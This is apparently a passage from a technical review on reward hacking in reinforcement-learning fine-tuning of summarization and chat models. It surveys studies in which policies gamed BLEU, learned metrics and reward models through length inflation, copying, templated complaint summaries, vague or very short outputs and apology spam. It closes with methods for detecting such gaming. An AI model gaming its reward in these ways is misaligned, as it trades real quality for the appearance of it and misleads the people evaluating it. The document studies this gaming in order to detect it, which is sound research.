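Likelihood can also enter a reward indirectly, through a prediction that another model makes from the summary. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to summarize the profiles and job searches of LinkedIn members. A larger model, fixed during training, used each summary and a job posting to predict whether the member would apply.

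The researchers compared two rewards for this task. The simpler one was 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. The other used the log probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$R = \pm\big(\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})\big)$$

The sign is positive if the member applied and negative otherwise. If the member applied and the larger model's probability for "yes" rises from 70% to 95%, the simple reward stays at 1, while the log-probability reward rises from 0.85 to 2.94. The log-probability reward was meant to give the policy more detailed feedback.

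The log-probability reward was easier to game. Training with it produced summaries that focused on the member's recent applications and neglected the rest of the profile. One example, based on invented data, ended by saying the member was extremely relevant to whole categories of jobs. GPT-o1 rated the summaries, and human annotators checked its ratings.

| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage of sources | Conciseness |
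|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Log probability | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |

Arora and colleagues think that the policy concentrated on whatever made the prediction more confident and dropped details that changed it only slightly. They limited rewards to between −4 and 6 to keep training stable, which may have made this worse. Half of the training examples were members who applied, so a summary that always made the larger model predict "yes" with near certainty would receive 6 half the time and −4 the other half. That averages 1, even though the summary wouldn't help distinguish members who applied from those who didn't. A summary that made "yes" and "no" equally likely would receive 0.

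The model still gamed the simple reward. Without controls on length, the summaries quickly grew longer, and some included an unrequested list of jobs the member might like. With penalties for both, the summaries made LinkedIn's own model more accurate at predicting members' responses to job postings. Its area under the ROC curve rose from 0.743 to 0.769, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### When a fixed formula works

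The strongest evidence for a simple reward comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to follow general instructions using BLEU as the reward. BLEU combines precision scores for sequences of one to four words, then lowers the score of any text shorter than the reference. A text half as long as its reference loses 63% of its score. Precision alone gives models an incentive to write very little, and this penalty removes much of that incentive.

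In a first test, BLEU agreed 74.2% of the time with people on which of two chatbot answers was better, using five references by different language models. Two strong reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6%, and always choosing the longer answer reached 65.1%. BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. It was above 72% with a single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but only 60.9% with one by a very small Qwen model, which is worse than choosing by length.

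They then trained three models on the 5,000 prompts where an untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The table shows each model's average score over four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | GRPO with a reward model | GRPO with BLEU | Developer's own chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 51.2 |
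| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward came close to training with the reward model for the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it for Llama, using a fraction of the compute. Training on BERTScore gave results comparable to BLEU.

Human judgments broadly agreed with the benchmarks. Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the 7B model trained on BLEU and one from the 7B model trained on the reward model. One annotator rated the BLEU model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. Both annotators were co-authors, though they had not seen any outputs beforehand. Their agreement was only fair, so the comparison rules out a large loss of quality but can't establish that the two models are equally good.

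The BLEU-trained model also wrote more factually accurate answers than the other two trained versions on two sets of questions, and matched the reward-model version on a third. A careful writer's reference contains correct names and figures, and repeating them raises an answer's BLEU score.

After training on BLEU, the smaller Qwen model opened 52% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. This probably wasn't gaming. The version trained on the reward model similarly opened 71% of its answers with "Sure!", and Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency already present in Qwen. A new habit after training is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless it also raises the score.

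Several conditions favored BLEU here. The references were mostly good, the brevity penalty discouraged short answers, and the models trained on each prompt only once. The Qwen models also had a lot to learn, because their developer had not yet trained them as chat models. The F1 reward for critiques failed only in long runs, so BLEU might also fail with more training.

### BERTScore and ROUGE-L with human ratings

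Results were less encouraging when training started from finished chat models. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 chat models with four different rewards. The models wrote long answers to questions and instructions rather than summaries, but people rated the results of training on BERTScore and ROUGE-L.

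The third reward was PrefBERT, the team's own metric. It is a small model (150 million parameters) that takes a reference and an answer together and predicts the rating a person would give, scaled from 0 to 1. The researchers trained it on about 19,000 rated answers. Like BERTScore, it needs a reference, but it learned from the ratings which differences matter. The fourth reward was a general reward model with 3 billion parameters.

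The table covers the 3B policies. Four of the researchers rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them, while GPT-4 rated answers to the whole test set. Both used a scale from 1 to 5.

| Reward | Human rating | GPT-4 rating | Words per answer | Repeated two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 194 | 4.7% |
| BERTScore | 3.23 | 3.49 | 180 | 4.6% |
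| ROUGE-L | 3.31 | 3.37 | 182 | 8.6% |
| PrefBERT | 3.36 | 3.98 | 258 | 4.3% |
| General reward model | 2.55 | 3.99 | 710 | 4.2% |

Human raters found that training against BERTScore or ROUGE-L left quality roughly unchanged, while GPT-4 judged that both made the model slightly worse. GPT-4's ratings fell much more for the 1.5B policy, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore. Humans did not rate the 1.5B answers.

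Policies trained on either reward tended to produce generic answers. When asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, they defined each technology instead. A standard definition is a safe way to match a reference that the policy has no access to. Training on ROUGE-L also nearly doubled the share of repeated word pairs.

Li and colleagues suggest that these rewards gave too weak a signal, because ROUGE-L rose by only 0.05 during training and BERTScore by 0.25. This explanation is doubtful because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so small differences can still have a large effect. A rise of 0.25 would also be very large for a raw BERTScore.

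Poor references are a more likely cause. Some came from a Reddit forum where people explain things casually, and a model that imitated the references through SFT got a human rating of only 1.93. Training a capable chat model to match such references is unlikely to improve it. The *BLEUBERI* experiments had better references and less capable starting models, so matching the references more closely helped.

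PrefBERT did better than the fixed formulas, but it is unclear by how much. People gave a 4 or 5 to 51% of the answers from the policy trained with PrefBERT, compared with about 42% for BERTScore and ROUGE-L and 38% for the starting model. However, the PrefBERT policy's overall average human rating (3.36) is lower than its average on each of the three datasets (3.5, 3.55 and 3.6), so at least one of these figures must be wrong. GPT-4 preferred the PrefBERT policy by a wider margin, but among the 3B policies it gave the highest rating to the one trained with the general reward model, whose answers people found far too long. People rated that policy below the ones trained with either fixed formula.

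### Agreement among samples as the reward

A similarity metric can also serve as a reward without any references. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, compared a policy's samples with one another. For $G$ samples from the same source, the reward for sample $y_i$ is its average similarity to the group:

$$R(y_i) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} u(y_i, y_j)$$

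The similarity $u$ is the learned metric BLEURT. The method builds on an older practice of generating many texts and keeping the one most similar to the rest. That often improves quality but requires many samples for every source. Training on the reward is meant to give the same benefit with a single sample.

The team trained on 5,000 XSum articles and tested on 500 others. They measured the results with ROUGE-Lsum, a version of ROUGE-L for summaries of several sentences, which they had not used in training. Across several families of models, most scores stayed the same or improved. The main exceptions were the two smallest Qwen2 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, whose scores fell.

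Testing with a different metric is a safeguard, since a policy that had only learned BLEURT's quirks would be unlikely to score higher on ROUGE. But ROUGE measures similarity to XSum's references, many of which contain facts missing from the article. Higher scores could mean better summaries or just a closer match to the style of BBC opening sentences.

Agreement is a sensible reward as long as a policy's mistakes vary. If one sample in eight gives the wrong date, it differs from the other seven and tends to get a lower reward. But if seven of the eight make the same mistake, the correct summary tends to get the lower reward. This may be why the smallest models got worse, since weak models are more likely to repeat an error.

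The reward also doesn't depend directly on the article. If a policy wrote the same sentence every time, its outputs would agree perfectly, whatever the sentence was. The researchers used no KL penalty, so only the starting policy's tendencies and the length of training kept the summaries based on the articles.

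## Training against a reward model

A reward model matches human judgments more often than ROUGE does and needs no reference summary, so it is a better target for training. But the reward model learned from a limited set of summaries, and training a policy against it moves the policy's summaries away from that set.

### Raising the score until quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect using the TL;DR dataset. They used PPO to train policies against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the KL penalty weight $\beta$ to control how strongly they optimized each policy. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, and the researchers compared these results with the preference rates the reward model predicted.

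Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, the model's predicted preference kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell, and eventually the two were anti-correlated.

With $\beta$ at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, the policies' KL divergence from the SFT model was 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The most extreme policy reached about 250 nats. Best-of-n sampling would need about $10^{109}$ samples to match that. The summaries had at most 48 tokens, so 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token, which means a typical token was at least 180 times as likely under this policy as under the SFT model. At 19 nats, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.5.

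The reward model was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, roughly three quarters of the final number, and none included text like that at the far end of this range. The only PPO-trained policy in the data had a KL divergence of 1.8 nats, and the most strongly selected summaries came from best-of-63 sampling, at 3.2 nats. For the final reward models, the team added comparisons of summaries from policies with divergences of up to 19 nats. The final policies reached 14 and 18 nats, so by this measure they stayed within the range that labelers had judged.

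Labelers found best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good when their average reward was the same, although the PPO policies had moved further from the SFT model. This matches what Gao and colleagues later found with a gold model. The sweep used one early, fairly small reward model, so preference may peak at a different point with other reward models.

### What the over-optimized summaries looked like

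The 250-nat policy wrote almost the same complaint about every post. One reference summary describes a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wants to learn gymnastics. The policy's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It then complains about the damage to his fitness and ends with a profane plea for change.

Other samples follow the same template, in which someone "stubbornly" does something "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". This is "negatively effecting" one or two areas of the writer's life, and the writer wants it to change, "pls halp". The policy used the template for a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge, a roommate who kept a guest's rent and a person who had been out of work for almost a year.

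Stiennon and colleagues described the samples as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, but said they still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. Some samples barely conveyed it. In one reference summary, the writer left a password saved on a work computer, and a replacement now watches Netflix all day. The policy's summary was about an employee who was postponing a replacement, with no mention of Netflix.

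The template probably exaggerates features that often appeared in good summaries in the training data, such as a conflict and a request for advice. "Pls halp" may be an extreme version of the pointless "What should I do?" that the final 1.3B reward model tended to favor.

Anyone who reads a few of these samples can tell that training has failed. A policy that is only slightly over-optimized is harder to detect, because its summaries may still look normal.

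### What moderate optimization achieved

The policies that the team stopped training earlier wrote summaries that labelers usually preferred to the references. Labelers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries 61% of the time and the 6.7B policy's about 70% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times the size of the 1.3B policy. They gave 45% of the 6.7B policy's summaries the top overall grade, 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of the 6.7B SFT model's summaries. The improvement was largest in coverage.

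The gains carried over to news articles, which the policy had not been trained to summarize. On CNN/DailyMail, the 6.7B policy had an average grade of 5.25, compared with 4.41 for the SFT model trained on the same Reddit posts. A model of the same size fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail references did only slightly better, at 5.40, and its summaries were 70% longer. The improvement on news is some evidence that the policy learned more than quirks of how labelers judged Reddit summaries, though the same team of labelers judged both.

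### Copying

A policy can also exploit the labelers' shortcuts, which a perfectly accurate reward model would reproduce. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues ran into this problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a year before the TL;DR study. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers chose the best of four summaries, and the team trained reward models on 60,000 of these choices.

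The resulting policies, which the researchers called "smart copiers", copied whole sentences from the source but skipped irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred their summaries to those of SFT models and even to the human references, but not to the first three sentences of the source.

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. They had instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Some labelers may also have treated copied text as a sign of accuracy because looking for it was quicker than checking the summary's facts.

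The researchers and the labelers had different ideas of a good summary. When choosing the best of four summaries on TL;DR, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 46% of the time (guessing would give 25%). The researchers warned that using the same labelers to train and evaluate a policy is "perilous". In that setup, a high win rate shows that the policy has learned what those labelers choose, which may not reflect what the researchers care about.

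This experience led to the careful training and supervision of labelers in the 2020 study. That study measured copying as the share of a summary's two-word sequences that also occur in the post in the same order. Between SFT and the end of training against the reward model, the share rose from 49.0% to 53.3% for the 1.3B models but fell from 48.9% to 46.0% for the 6.7B models, so copying can't explain the larger policy's success. The 2020 study also used larger models and started from SFT models, so better labeling may not be the only reason that copying stopped being a problem.

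### Length

Length is harder to classify as an exploit, because a longer summary can cover more. Stiennon and colleagues estimated its effect by fitting a model to their human comparisons:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\!\left(q_A - q_B + c\,\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

Here $q$ is a constant for each policy, $\ell$ is the length of a summary, $c$ is the effect of length, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves the difference between the policies.

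With length controlled in this way, labelers' preference for the 6.7B policy over the references dropped by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between this policy and the SFT model of the same size, and the policy did better than the SFT model at every summary length. Part of the improvement explained by length may be genuine, since labelers value coverage. But the reward model favored longer summaries more than people did, which suggests that some of the extra length was gaming.

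Without a tight length limit, the effect can be much larger. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three tasks: answering general questions at length (WebGPT), using preferences from human labels; answering technical questions (Stack), using website upvotes; and conversation (RLCD), using preferences from a language model.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token ranges. They compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group, then averaged these gains, giving more weight to larger groups. The result estimates how much the reward would have risen if the answers had stayed the same length.

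| Task | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Gain in reward | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost the whole gain came from longer answers. This estimate is uncertain because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share of the gain not due to length rose to only 15%. Stack answers were already close to the length limit before PPO, so making them longer could add less.

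The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that used nothing but length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The table gives each method's win rate against the SFT model, according to a set of language-model judges.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
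| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of 8 answers from the SFT model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the reward models. Even if the judges favored long answers, that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, answers from the length-trained policy won more often than the longest-of-8 answers, although they averaged only 118 tokens compared with 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and other filler, so the policy lengthened its answers with more description instead.

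A win over the SFT model is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned anything from the reward model beyond a preferred length. The tasks weren't summarization, and people didn't judge the answers. TL;DR's 48-token limit leaves a policy less room to gain reward through length.

### Short and vague summaries

A reward for factual accuracy pushes in the opposite direction, because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an existing entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, as the reward model. It had learned from general examples of entailment, not from people's preferences between summaries. The reward was the log probability that the article entails the summary, combined with a KL penalty.

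The researchers trained T5 models of three sizes on XSum. The smallest, with 220 million parameters, gamed the reward by writing summaries about half as long as the references. With the same settings, summaries from the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters stayed close to their original length.

Human raters answered yes-or-no questions about the largest model's summaries of 100 articles. Each entailment score is the percentage of summaries across the whole test set that the reward model classified as entailed.

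| Summaries | Entailment score | Supported by the article | Covers what matters | Concise | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum references | – | 24% | 63% | 30% | – |
| SFT | 64% | 27% | 62% | 35% | 21.7 |
| Trained, stronger KL penalty | 83% | 39% | 71% | 45% | 20.1 |
| Trained, weaker KL penalty | 95% | 57% | 78% | 61% | 17.7 |

The policy with the weaker penalty improved on everything except ease of understanding, which was already at 99%. Its ROUGE-1 score fell from 45.3 to 41.8, but moving away from the references was probably an improvement, since raters found only 24% of them fully supported. The average length of passages copied from the articles hardly changed, although the team had feared that the policy would copy from them.

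After training, 95% of summaries passed the entailment check, but people accepted only 57%. The gap was about as large before training. Training raised the pass rate by 31 points and the human acceptance rate by 29, so nearly all of the gain was real. With the stronger penalty, the pass rate rose by 19 points and the acceptance rate by only 12. The raters saw just 100 articles, so this difference between the two policies may be due to chance.

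Roit and colleagues also examined how the policy with the stronger penalty earned its reward, using 60 summaries whose entailment test result changed during training, nearly always from fail to pass. In 27 cases the policy had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime in a report of an arrest. In 13 it had used vaguer wording, such as saying that two astronauts had "returned to Earth" rather than "landed in Florida". These changes avoid errors but lose a little information. The smallest model's collapse was a more extreme form of the same strategy.

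Most of the remaining errors were small. Raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the policy with the weaker penalty, and 28 of these contained an added name, number, place or job title. One called a man an ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The reward model had accepted most of these additions, so the policy couldn't learn to avoid them. The reward model may have accepted them because it drew on facts from its own training.

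The two kinds of reward produced different summaries on TL;DR. Those from OpenAI's 6.7B policy averaged 37 words, and those from the entailment-trained policy averaged 27. On a separate question-based measure of accuracy, the OpenAI policy scored 74.2. The entailment-trained policy scored 77.6, up from 74.3 for the SFT model it started from. OpenAI's labelers had weighed accuracy against coverage, so it isn't surprising that a policy trained on their choices wrote longer summaries that were no more accurate on this measure.

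### Patterns in the training data

A reward model can also pick up patterns that, unlike copying and length, have no obvious connection to quality. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) identified three sources of such errors: systematically wrong labels, harmless features that happen to occur with good labels, and kinds of text missing from the training data.

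They first tested each source on sudoku, where a program can check every answer. A small language model received the first part of a grid and had to write the rest. The reward was a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that the completed grid was valid.

| Flaw in the classifier's training data | Classifier's accuracy on test grids | Average reward in training | Valid grids the policy wrote |
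|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of grids were invalid but labeled valid, and all of these ended in 7 | 99.3% | Above 0.8 | Below 15% |
| Nearly all invalid grids repeated a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | About 0.96 | 7% |
| Every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | Above 0.8 | Below 10% |

In the first experiment, 500 of the million labels were wrong, marking invalid grids as valid. Only these 500 grids ended in 7, so the classifier learned to accept any grid that did, and about 85% of the policy's grids soon ended in 7. A model trained to imitate the grids labeled valid, including the 500 bad ones, was right 75% of the time. High accuracy on test data did not reveal the problem because the test grids had the same flaws as the training grids.

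The researchers found similar problems in real data. They trained a reward model on expert annotations of errors in Chinese-to-English translations, then used it to score each word of a policy's output. The experts had marked 98% of the ellipses ("...") in the data as correct. After training, more than three quarters of the policy's translations contained an ellipsis. In another run, the policy favored the word "conduct" and produced nonsense such as countries being "able to conduct the evidence". The best BLEU score in any run was 21.0, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning.

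Their summarization example shows what can happen when a classifier's training data has a gap. The task was to write a summary faithful to every article in a group, and the reward came from a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. The policy learned to write even shorter ones, and over 90% of its summaries had two tokens or fewer. A summary that short can hardly contradict an article, but it isn't useful.

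Pang and colleagues set out to show that these failures can happen, and for the first sudoku experiment they tuned the KL penalty to get the highest reward rather than the best grids. Their results don't show how common such failures are. They also used small models, and it isn't clear whether larger ones would do better. Only the smallest summarizer collapsed in the entailment experiments, but Pang and colleagues cite earlier work on traffic control and other simulations in which more capable systems exploited a flawed reward more. These findings are compatible, because a larger summarizer starts from better summaries and so has less to gain from a crude trick, but it may also be able to learn subtler ones.

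### Training without a separate reward model

DPO learns directly from comparisons, so a policy has no separate reward model to exploit, but the same rise and fall occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports an experiment on TL;DR with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method and size. GPT-4 judged quality by comparing the policies' summaries with the reference summaries.

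All three methods use the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's. Let $m$ be the implicit reward of the preferred summary minus that of the rejected one. The methods differ in how their loss depends on $m$.

| Method | Loss | Loss at $m=0$ | Loss at $m=1$ | Loss at $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
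| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 |

DPO always lowers its loss by widening the gap. SLiC stops once the gap reaches 1, while IPO also penalizes a wider gap.

As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. The researchers fitted the win rates with Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n, a quadratic in $d$, fit about as well, so the data aren't enough to choose between their two formulas.

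The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while larger ones had higher win rates and deteriorated less. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO stayed closer to the starting model, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimization. When the penalty was weak, the 6.9B models usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Overfitting from repeated passes over the same comparisons can't explain a peak this early.

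The decline must have another cause, because these methods don't score new summaries during training. The researchers point out that the comparisons leave most of the policy's behavior undetermined. Suppose one labeler prefers summary A to summary B, another prefers B, and the starting model finds both equally likely. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives A and B the same probability. A policy that writes each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that always writes a third summary that nobody has judged.

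In a small artificial example with a single comparison, all three methods shifted probability to sequences that were not in the data, and the preferred sequence became less likely. On TL;DR, win rates were higher when the likelihood of preferred summaries dropped moderately, but lower when it dropped further.

These policies exploited length, among other features, and the weaker models' implicit rewards depended on it most. Adding a length correction to the DPO loss did not prevent the decline. The implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons did not help identify the best policy either, since it had no clear relation to the win rate among models of the same size. GPT-4 was the only judge in the main experiments, so a bias in its judgments could have shifted the peaks.

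### Results from 2026

Reward models still have such faults. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology. The policy apologized more and more, which raised its reward, and training collapsed. Apologies may have been common in the preferred answers of the training data, for example in polite refusals. This single case doesn't show how often training fails this way.

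The same project includes new training runs on TL;DR, which were much more successful. The policy and the reward model were both Pythia models already trained on TL;DR data. For each post, the policy generated four summaries of at most 50 tokens. The main training method, RLOO, is similar to GRPO but compares each summary's reward with the average reward of the other three. GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

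| Training | Win rate over the references |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 42.3% |
| GRPO | 75.2% |
| RLOO | 75.3% |
| RLOO, with extra training of the reward model beforehand | 67.3% |
| RLOO, with a reward model that adapts to the policy | 81.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the win rate by 33 points over about a million sampled summaries. The starting win rate is close to the 43% that human labelers gave a larger SFT model in 2020, but the judges differ, so the final figures aren't directly comparable with the 2020 results. Training the reward model further made the policy worse, which fits the earlier evidence that improving a reward model in isolation doesn't reliably improve the policy.

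Length also still affects win rates. Huang and colleagues used RLOO to train two chat models on general instructions and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, which reports win rates with and without a correction for length. Qwen2.5-3B's answers became 43% longer, and its win rate rose by 10.2 points without the correction and 6.4 points with it. Its score on MT-Bench, another test of chat models, stayed at 6.4 out of 10. Llama-3-8B's answers became 15% longer, and its win rate rose by 7.6 points without the correction and 5.5 points with it.

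## Detecting and limiting metric gaming

Developers usually save several copies of a policy during training, called checkpoints, and then pick one to use. If they used a score to train the policy or pick the checkpoint, they can't use the same score to show that the result is good. They need a held-out metric, one not used in training or selection, whose errors differ from those of the score they used.

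### Why the training score can't certify the result

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score is enough to inflate that score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and their measured win rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest of the ten will be about 3 points too high. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new documents removes this error. But if the reward model overrates long summaries, it will overrate the policy's long summaries on the new documents too.

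A held-out metric that shares the reward's biases also overstates gains in quality. Write the reward as $r = q + s + e_r$ and the held-out metric as $m = q + s + e_m$, where $q$ is quality, $s$ is the error they share, and $e_r$ and $e_m$ are their separate errors. Suppose all four parts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Summaries with a reward 3 points above average are then, on average, 1 point higher in quality and 1 point higher in shared error, so the held-out metric rises by 2 points, twice the real gain.

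For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on the TL;DR comparisons to produce 25 reward models. The reward models were similarly accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest of three sizes, their accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Each model's picks also got higher scores from reward models that shared its pretraining run than from those that didn't.

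The team judged the trained policies with two evaluators: a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on them. PaLM 2's judgments showed more cases in which stronger optimization lowered the win rate.

### A policy evaluated on its own reward

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to raise its scores on UniEval, a learned metric that rates coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance separately. For each quality, their method, hypervolume optimization (HVO), takes a summary's lead over the lowest score in its group and adds 0.1. It then multiplies the results, so training favors summaries with balanced scores. With two qualities, a summary that leads by 0.4 on both gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one that leads by 0.8 on one and 0 on the other gets 0.9 × 0.1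 = 0.09, although its total lead is the same.

The table lists the average of the four UniEval scores for news articles and for US bills.

| System | CNN/DailyMail | BillSum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 0.879 | 0.892 |
| GPT-4, no further training | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO on UniEval | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HVO on UniEval | 0.943 | 0.928 |

Apart from summary length, Song and colleagues reported only UniEval scores and a hypervolume score calculated from them, with no human ratings or independent metric. The results show that HVO raises UniEval scores more than ordinary GRPO does. They can't support the paper's conclusion that the 7B model summarizes about as well as GPT-4, because only the 7B model was trained on UniEval, the metric used to compare them. Song and colleagues justified using UniEval by its strong correlation with human judgments, but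 that correlation may not hold for a model trained on it.

One warning sign was that the summaries became drastically shorter during training when UniEval was the only reward. The team attributed this to instability in GRPO and added a reward for compressing articles about as much as human summaries do. Another possible cause is that UniEval overrates very short summaries. Human ratings could have tested this.

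### Designing a sound evaluation

An evaluation should cover several checkpoints, because a score for the final policy alone can't show that quality rose and then fell. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues graded their policies every 20 training steps with two language-model judges. One was GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training reward. The other, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost about 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for periodic checks but not for scoring every training sample.

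The shapes of the training and independent judges' score curves matter more than the gap between them. A judge that is always 5 points too generous raises its whole curve by 5 points without changing its shape, so a constant bias can't make the independent score fall while the training score rises. The independent judge's errors could still change as the policy's style changes, so people should check some of its verdicts.

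Plotting scores against KL divergence from the starting model, rather than against training steps, makes runs of the same training method easier to compare. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy nearly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty instead of taking the whole curve from a single run, because a half-trained policy may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its divergence.

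Comparisons also need summaries of similar length, and asking a model for a certain length may not be enough. When Zarei and colleagues asked four models for summaries a tenth as long as the article, 60% of the best model's first drafts were within 10% of the target, compared with 7% of the worst model's. They therefore had a program count the words and send each draft back to the model with the size of the error, up to 100 times. All but 4 of the 800 summaries eventually met the target. A fine-tuned policy may not follow such instructions. In that case, evaluators can limit the comparison to pairs of similar length, or adjust for length statistically, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Results without length control are still worth reporting, because users will see the summaries at their natural length.

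Evaluators should report BERTScore precision and recall separately. It also helps to count simple features at every checkpoint, such as length, copied passages and numbers, and compare them with the same features in the preference data. A feature that moves far outside its original range is worth checking for gaming.

The final check is a blind human comparison, in which raters see two summaries in random order without knowing which system wrote which. Ideally, these raters did not label the training data. A win rate based on 400 comparisons has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and halving that margin takes 1,600 comparisons. Raters should judge accuracy separately, because readers may prefer a fluent summary without noticing that it is wrong.

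### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. A policy trains against a reward model, and evaluators compare three of its checkpoints with the SFT model it started from. BERTScores are rescaled, and each human win rate comes from 400 blind comparisons.

| Checkpoint | KL (nats) | Reward | Words | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall | Win rate, model judge | Win rate, people | Win rate, people, matched length |
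|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 0.0 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.38 | – | – | – |
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 33 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 61% | 62% | 59% |
| B | 15 | 1.8 | 41 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 67% | 60% | 54% |
| C | 40 | 2.6 | 58 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 71% | 46% | 40% |

Checkpoint A is a real improvement by these raters' standards. They prefer it by more than the margin of error, even when summaries are matched for length, and no other score conflicts with that preference.

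Between A and B, the reward and the model judge's win rate keep rising, but people's preference doesn't. The drops from 62% to 60% and from 59% to 54% could both be chance, because the margin of error for a difference between two such win rates is about 7 points. The table shows no clear benefit from further training, but it doesn't show that B is worse than A.

By C, the policy is over-optimized. Its human win rate is 14 points below B's, twice the margin. C's overall win rate of 46% is too close to 50% to establish that it is worse than the SFT model, but it is clearly worse when summaries are matched for length. The length of C's summaries therefore hid part of the decline and can't be their only fault.

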